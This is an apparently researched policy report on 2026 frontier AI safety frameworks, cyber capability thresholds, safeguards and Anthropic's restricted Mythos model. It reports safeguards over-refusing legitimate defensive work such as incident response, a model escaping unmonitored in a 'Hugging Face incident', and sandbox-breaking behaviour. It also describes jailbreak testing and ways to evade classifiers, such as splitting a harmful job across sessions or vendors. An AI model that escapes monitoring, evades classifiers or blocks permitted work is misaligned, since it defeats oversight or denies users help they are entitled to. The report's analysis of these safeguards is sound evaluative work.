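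OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its five criteria. Failing the criteria explains why persuasion is no longer a tracked category, but not why OpenAI also left it off the research list. The 2026 trials make that omission harder to defend, because they show that models have an advantage over expert humans, which nobody had demonstrated in April 2025.

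Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that the risk should be taken seriously because manipulation wrongs a person by undermining their ability to decide, even if the attempt fails, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

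The threshold hasn't yet stopped a prominent release. Google DeepMind used early results from the same research to assess Gemini 3 Pro, judged it to be below the threshold, and released it in November 2025. Future decisions will be difficult because someone will have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for severe harm using trials that can only produce harmless changes of mind.

In February 2025, an OpenAI document about deep research, its agent for writing long reports, originally linked the decision to keep the model out of the API to unfinished work on persuasion risks. OpenAI then said that the wording was a mistake and that the two were unrelated. OpenAI restricted Voice Engine and Sora over copies of real people's voices and faces, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview and OpenAI limited Astra over hacking. Since GPT-2, no laboratory has prominently cited persuasiveness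 as a reason for holding back a text model.

Withholding a model would also achieve less now than it did in 2019. The small Llama model that matched GPT-4o after persuasion training was open-weight, and the training needed only past conversations and a way to choose between replies. A laboratory can still close the accounts of people who run influence operations on its own service, but those people can switch to an open-weight model trained in the same way.

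## How a test result becomes a cyber risk level

Hacking is easier to test than manipulation because an exploit either works or it doesn't. But before a company can decide what to do with a model, someone still has to judge whether its results, such as a score of 39% on a set of browser flaws, mean it has crossed a capability threshold.

### What a threshold consists of

A threshold specifies an ability, the evidence that would show whether a model has it, and the safeguards that become mandatory if it does.

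Companies choose the ability by imagining how an attack would happen. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to write detailed scenarios that cover the attacker, the flaws and techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage, and then to look for bottlenecks that a model could remove. For example, a criminal group might have ten people who can write phishing emails but only one who can write exploits. A model that writes exploits would help that group most.

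The evidence comes mainly from capability tests. OpenAI considers warning scores, but its decision also "reflects holistic judgment", including how far its Safety Advisory Group trusts each test. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an earlier alert threshold to warn that a model might reach one before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, Google can change the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also lets Google move the threshold after a model has crossed it.

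When safeguards start to apply depends on the company and the risk level. At OpenAI's High level, a model needs strong security, protections against misuse before outsiders get access, and protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. Google requires protections against misuse only for external release, though it expects to secure the model's weights earlier. It handles misaligned behaviour through separate levels, which concern a model's ability to do AI research and to act stealthily.

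### The thresholds compared

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and a model can reach either in two ways. Google has one critical level for cyber, which covers models that help someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack. Google generally works back from severe harm to the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. According to Krishna and colleagues, Amazon's threshold concerns what a model lets a non-expert do.

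| Threshold | Ability | Target | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, first route | Automates complete cyber operations | "Reasonably hardened" targets | Not specified |
| OpenAI High, second route | Automates finding and exploiting flaws | "Operationally relevant" flaws | Not specified |
| OpenAI Critical, first route | Finds zero-days of all severity levels and writes working exploits | Many hardened, critical real-world systems | None |
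| OpenAI Critical, second route | Devises and carries out new attack strategies from start to finish | Hardened targets | Sets a broad goal |
| Google critical level | Helps with cyberattacks enough to make severe harm possible | Depends on the harm scenario | Attacker uses the model's help |
| Amazon critical threshold | Enables finding and exploiting flaws beyond what public tools and research allow | High-value flaws | A non-expert works with the model |
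| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | |

OpenAI's Critical level concerns how much a model can do alone, while Amazon's threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the model than with existing tools. A model that could guide a beginner through an attack might cross Amazon's threshold while falling well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Benchmarks and cyber ranges work fairly well for testing what a model can do alone, but measuring uplift requires tests with people.

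Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite draws a conclusion about cyber risk that doesn't match the threshold it was meant to test. On Cybench's 40 puzzles, the model improved on an earlier one by 7.5%, or three puzzles if that means percentage points. Security specialists then tested the model on practice networks, first on its own, then with extra information, and finally as a person's assistant. Krishna and colleagues concluded that it would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to find and exploit new high-value flaws. But the threshold refers to non-experts, who might gain more from a model than people who already know the basics, and it doesn't require the flaws to be new. The low puzzle scores make it plausible that the model is below the threshold anyway, but the stated conclusion doesn't quite establish that. The report also names outside auditors for its other two risk areas but none for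 cyber.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk levels in almost the same words as its Preparedness Framework, with High corresponding to Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3. But the two documents define severe harm very differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If OpenAI had calculated its ability thresholds from the size of the harm, the thresholds should have differed too, so it seems more likely that OpenAI chose levels of ability that experts could agree on.

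### What Anthropic does instead

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has no threshold for hacking. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

Hacking skill still matters indirectly under the policy. The third threshold reflects the concern that a model Anthropic relies on heavily, and that has access to sensitive systems, could use that skill to sabotage safety work or the training of its successors. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it describes its models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the protections in place, and argues that the benefits justify the remaining risk. It handles harm short of catastrophe through its usage rules and other work, and addresses legal definitions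 of catastrophe in separate documents.

So when Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, it wasn't applying a cyber threshold from this policy. That gave it more freedom to respond to what the model could do, but outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against, and they won't have one if Anthropic decides differently about a similar model.

### "Many", "hardened" and "without human intervention"

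OpenAI's first condition for Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The Preparedness Framework doesn't give a number for "many" or define "hardened". Three browsers might count as many, since only a few browser engines are in wide use, but three small business programs probably wouldn't.

Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, counts as "hardened". It had several layers of defence, but no recent patches and nobody to respond to alarms. However, the models did invent their own route after receiving only a goal, which is close to what the rest of OpenAI's second condition requires.

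OpenAI has also loosened the wording about human involvement. When it announced Astra's rating in September, it quoted the formal conditions but said the result meant that the model could work "without a person guiding each step". Someone who steps in twice during a 40-hour run has intervened, but isn't guiding each step. The explanation also left out the requirement that exploits cover all severity levels. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for a general audience, and the evidence for the rating was strong in other respects. But the two wordings leave unclear how much human help would have disqualified the model.

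Companies can define such terms more tightly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 after readers found it unclear, and the current policy includes a worked example. If progress in a normal year amounts to a ninefold gain, doubling the speed means an 81-fold gain in one year, as much as two normal years would bring. Without the example, a reader might have expected an 18-fold gain. OpenAI could similarly define "hardened", for instance by listing the defences that have to be switched on.

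### Proving an ability, or failing to exclude it

When tests leave doubt about whether a model has the ability named in a threshold, its risk level depends on what the company does by default. Suppose the assessors think, after all the tests, that there is a 40% chance the model has the ability. A company that acts only on proof will treat the model as below the threshold, while a company that acts unless it can rule out the ability will treat the same model, with the same results, as above it.

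OpenAI has chosen the cautious default at least twice. In February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, which was the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards.

Then on August 7, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1.

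Precaution is a sensible response to weak tests, and laboratories will probably need it more often. As more benchmarks saturate, more models will fall into the range where nobody can show whether they have the ability.

About seven months separate the first High launch from the first Critical rating, but that interval doesn't measure how fast the models improved, because the first High rating was precautionary. GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached High, and if a later model was the first to do so, the true interval was shorter. Precaution is also much more disruptive to a company at Critical than at High, since it can interrupt development as well as limit a product. The company therefore has an incentive to accept evidence that a model is below Critical.

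### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. After the group makes its recommendation, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

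This arrangement lets the specialists advise on a decision but not block it. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and by the time a case reaches the board, the people below have normally decided how to present it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. This is a modest check, because some of them will know whether the summary is accurate.

According to ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body at Google has to approve the argument that a model at a critical level is safe enough before general release. Google can skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body accepts the risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes other parts of the April 2026 revision but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for still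 relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Anthropic also makes its own decisions, but it aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. For models that reach its automated research threshold, it plans a review by at least one expert with no stake in the result. Hacking ability alone doesn't bring a model to that threshold. Reviewers can criticise the reasoning in a report, and the public can read a partly redacted version.

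### Anthropic drops a pledge

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge to pause development when adequate safeguards were missing. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

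Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models and leaves the others to set the pace of development. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but says the goals are "not hard commitments".

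The argument is strongest if competitors would continue at the same speed. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", although it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A pledge to pause was most valuable in a close race, which is when the new policy releases the company from it. No laboratory will commit if each waits for the others to do so first. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to follow more of its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but someone would still have to verify what those developers are doing.

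OpenAI and Google also take competitors into account. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune reported criticism of a clause that lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has done this, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under these policies, each release may add little risk on its own even while the general level of protection falls.

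### The Preparedness Framework rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models will be able to do. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons.

The incident exposed a weakness in any system that bases safeguards on a model's estimated ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A threshold that mainly governs release also gives little protection against a research model that nobody intends to release.

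The 2025 framework also lacked detailed examples of safeguards for Critical, its highest risk level, though it included them for High. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

There is no sign that it did. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 text and described the necessary safeguards in separate announcements. It also slowed development but did not stop it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. That is defensible if the stricter controls announced on August 7 count as the missing standard, since OpenAI paused the work that didn't meet them. On a stricter reading, OpenAI didn't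 really set the rule in advance, because it wrote the standard in the same week it needed it.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of its framework by late 2026. On September 28, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, it described safety cases and reviews at each stage of development as already in use, and wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. Under the 2025 version, the group has a role in every deployment the framework covers. The November wording may just be loose, but outsiders can't tell whether the group's role has changed until OpenAI publishes the new rules.

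### What a safety case adds

A threshold determines when a company needs protections, and a safety case must contain the argument that the protections it chose are enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) specify in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this argument must be "defensible" and concern deployment "in a given context".

A laboratory that wants to give 500 vetted security firms access to a model that can write exploits might argue that this access won't lead to severe harm. That claim rests on smaller ones: that the firms are who they say they are, that an intruder who steals an account can't do much before someone notices, and that the model won't attack anything outside its task. Each of these needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to open false accounts, the time monitors took to catch a simulated thief, and tests of the model's behaviour.

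Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. If monitors take six hours to notice a thief and the model can write a serious exploit in two hours, the second claim fails, however good the identity checks are. A checklist might have recorded only that the company had both identity checks and monitoring. The words "in a given context" matter too, because an argument about 500 firms does not cover five million ordinary users.

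*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for decisions about development as well as release. OpenAI's plans for training runs follow the same idea. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model doesn't exist yet and may have abilities the developer doesn't expect. The developer can't rely on the finished model's good behaviour, so it has to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

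In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" instead of a fixed list of protections, which is close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. A company can also write a persuasive case for a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues use the word "defensible", which implies that somebody will challenge the argument, and Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether such arguments are adequate.

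## Safeguards between the model and the user

A safety case for a model that can write exploits depends largely on the safeguards between a user's request and the model's answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several, because any one of them will sometimes fail.

### One request, several checks

Suppose someone outside any vetted programme gives GPT-6 Astra the source code of a popular file server and asks for a chain of exploits that would take over a machine running it.

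The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse cyber work that its policy forbids, partly through simulated agent tasks in which the model has to both act and answer safely. When deciding whether to refuse, the model can use the whole conversation and whatever its tools return, but it usually can't verify who the user is. Refusing takes almost no extra computing, but the model also turns down some legitimate work. OpenAI can apply a stricter setting to accounts it has rated as higher risk, under which Astra also refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept.

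Classifiers may still stop Astra after it starts to answer. Some of them read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines it. If the check finds the answer harmless, the output resumes. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

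Other classifiers read the messages themselves. A fast one checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks anything high-risk. For users without vetted access, developing chained exploits counts as high-risk, so this check should stop the file-server request even if the model had complied.

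Anthropic releases one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, is available to approved organisations. When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so users with harmless questions still get help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

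The request also becomes part of the account's history. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a review by a person. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, withdraw advanced cyber functions or ban the account. Many people use its models through another company's product, so OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user. It can then act against one person without cutting off the company's other users. These reviews take staff time, and OpenAI can't take back an exploit that the user already has.

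Astra also has a separate monitor for harm caused by the agent exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent can take a harmful action before the monitor stops it.

### What the checks cost

Anthropic has published detailed figures for one set of classifiers, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

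Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic added a probe, a simple calculation on activations that the model has already produced. The probe screens every exchange and passes only the ones it flags to the classifier. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses a little extra computing rather than causing a refusal.

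The combined system adds about 1% to computing costs. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That refusal rate will probably be hard to match with classifiers for hacking, because far more people ask for help with code than ask questions resembling ones about nerve agents.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 0.1% are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. That makes 10,940 flags, of which only 8.7% are correct.

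In general, if a share *p* of requests is malicious, and the classifier flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the legitimate ones, then

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, *f* matters much more than *s*. Raising *s* from 95% to 99% would add only 40 correct flags. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.05% would remove about 9,500 wrong flags, and roughly two thirds of those left would be correct.

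Spending five minutes on each of the 10,940 flags would take a person more than 900 hours, so a laboratory needs software to choose which cases people review. Banning every flagged account isn't an option either, because in this example it could punish about ten honest users for each malicious one.

Looking at several requests from the same account helps detect misuse, but errors across those requests aren't independent. A security researcher's work looks suspicious every day, so the researcher may collect more flags than an intruder who needs only one answer. OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

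### When the text doesn't reveal the intent

A better classifier can reduce these errors only if malicious and legitimate requests differ in some way it can detect. The maintainer and the intruder can send identical text when they ask for proof of a flaw in the hospital appointment program, so a classifier that reads only the request has to treat them alike.

Anthropic accepts that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission. For Fable 5, it sorted cyber requests into four categories:

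| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving between machines | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
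| Benign | Secure coding, incident response, analysing malware, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through by mistake. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only tasks that weren't dangerous anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

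One of the category boundaries looks especially hard to enforce. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not those that only Fable could find. Before the search, neither the user nor the classifier can determine which kind is present.

An intruder can also split a harmful job into parts that each look like ordinary programming. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may not flag any of them, so the developer has to connect the requests. OpenAI's threat model includes work spread across sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk, but this helps only after something has made the account look suspicious.

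Some business customers have privacy agreements under which the laboratory doesn't keep their conversations, so it has no history to search for misuse. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic opened for public testing in November. It looks for misuse spread over many of these customers' requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. An intruder who divides the job between several companies' models would still be hard to catch, because each company has only part of the record.

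### Testing the safeguards with jailbreaks

The simplest test is a fixed set of hostile prompts. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past earlier GPT models. The refusal rates mentioned earlier, 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from the cyber prompts in this set. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in Astra's training, to check whether that training carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

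If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). The match with Sol's refusal rate is a coincidence. The same calculation for Sol gives more than 99%.

But real attempts are correlated. Someone who slightly rewords a failed prompt will probably fail again, while someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse it until the developer notices. The prompts in the set are also much more hostile than ordinary traffic, and OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses in its products. On one set of biology prompts from the same test, Sol refused only 5.8%, but other safeguards check the answers in ChatGPT, so the other 94% would not necessarily have succeeded there. The cyber scores are good evidence that Astra's own refusals have improved, but they don't measure how much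 harmful help reaches users.

Adaptive tests are harder because the attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. OpenAI scores these tests by the worst result, so a model passes only if it resists every attack. Astra did better than earlier models.

Anthropic let an automated attacker continue for up to 400 turns and go back to an earlier point whenever the system blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. The 5.4% isn't comparable with Astra's 8.5% failure rate, which comes from a fixed set of prompts and a model without its outer safeguards.

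Bounty programs pay outsiders to find weaknesses in safeguards. Fable 5's program drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked for a specific task, but no universal jailbreak, which would work across many kinds of forbidden request.

In 1,700 hours of work, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the weapons classifiers but no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on that system, reports that no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Under this definition of "universal", an attack could have got full answers to seven of the questions without contradicting the result.

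A jailbreak can also make a model less useful. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on hard science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. OpenAI's outside testers therefore looked for jailbreaks that got the model to do forbidden work without destroying its skill at that work. Four private organisations tested Astra and received feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

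OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. The company says it has added mitigations and is still testing them. OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies, and one part of the search used about 200,000 GPU-hours on Astra alone. The outside teams may have failed because they had less information and computing power, so their result is only modest evidence that Astra is hard to jailbreak. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

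### How serious is a jailbreak?

Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded to their report with export controls that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

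Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

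Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Developers can raise the calculated score but not lower it.

A jailbreak's score depends on the date. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have counted as serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it means a jailbreak's score can fall because another company has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers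 can now do more harm.

### What defenders complain about

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Security staff could also be interrupted far more often than the average suggests. If 3% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one, the average would still be below 5%.

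According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that in his first tests Fable 5 passed routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own list, however, classes incident response as benign.

An independent benchmark suggests that specialised work triggers the safeguards more often than average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

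Blocks can also interrupt the response to a real attack. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026) relays an Axios report about OpenCode, an open platform that intruders attacked continuously for two days. Frontier models helped with the investigation at first, but refused once staff tried to upload code that might be malicious. OpenCode could continue the investigation only after getting less restricted access from OpenAI.

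A product engineer made a similar complaint in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude had found a simple flaw in the engineer's own product, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up protection from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He also pointed out that criminals can use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

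These accounts can't show how common the problem is, but both companies admit it exists. OpenAI said it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt long tasks that don't appear to involve security.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If the 60% figure and Anthropic's assessment are both right, and people were asking for similar things, most of the cyber requests Fable 5.1 blocked were safe to answer. This is the result to expect from the arithmetic above when few requests are malicious.

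Google's safeguards are harder to compare with these because its framework sets out when protections are necessary, but not how often they fail or block legitimate work. The severity scale Google is helping to draft could make it easier to compare jailbreaks of different companies' models, but it would not show how much legitimate work each company's filters refuse.

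## Withholding a model: Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic developed the safeguards on Fable 5 after deciding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to sell without them. When the company announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it didn't plan to make the model generally available.

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, which it had never done before. Staff got access on February 24, and testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these hacking skills as the main reason for restricting the model.

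The same document describes limits to the model's skills. In one test, Anthropic gave the model crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked it 250 times to turn one into an exploit, with the browser's sandbox removed. Nearly every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.6. The large number of working exploits therefore reflects the model's reliability more than the number of flaws it could exploit. Outside testers also found that it couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches.

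Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement, since its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking. It states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

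The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changed its assessment of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline. Some partners had been using the model for several weeks before April 7, so whether Anthropic was late probably depends on when partner access counts as a release.

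### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to organisations it thought could use the model for defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

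The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected partners to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure individual machines and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organisation if shared equally. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

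Anthropic's classifiers monitored for misuse, such as writing a computer worm, but didn't block anything. Partners were given the model for work such as exploit development and penetration testing, which the classifiers on a public model would block. The arrangement therefore relied heavily on choosing trustworthy partners. An intruder who stole a partner's account could have kept using the model until somebody acted on an alert.

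Partners handled flaws in their own products. For open-source software, Anthropic itself searched the code and paid six security firms to reproduce the findings and write reports for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings instead, and Anthropic sent those directly. It normally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.

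In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). This brought the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg reported that the company declined to name the new organisations (*Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

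### A head start, and who gets it

Anthropic argued that restricting Mythos Preview would give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers got a similar model. It expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted this argument, but observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz. He also checked Anthropic's claim about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and found a recent fix in the public code surrounded by lines of about that age.

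Few of the other claims were as easy to check. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found 40 public catalogue entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one that named Glasswing. This was weak evidence against the programme, since most of its findings were still confidential, but it does show that much of the case for restricting the model rested on Anthropic's word at the time.

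The commercial objection is harder to settle. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and sold access to the model through their cloud services. Anthropic gained publicity and close relationships with some of the largest buyers of software. But it also gave up the revenue from a general release, and the flaws confirmed by Mozilla and others were real whatever the company's motives.

On its face, concentration of access seems to me the stronger objection. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had the model, while their competitors had to ask Anthropic for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access. A regional hospital would benefit when Microsoft repaired Windows, but it couldn't use the model to examine its own booking system.

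OpenAI has objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, but it was also vetting researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models. It and Anthropic therefore disagreed mostly about how many defenders to admit and how to choose them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A programme with 200 members could therefore only be a temporary measure.

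### One model, two sets of safeguards

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Judging by its benchmark scores, the underlying model was at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so the change was in the safeguards.

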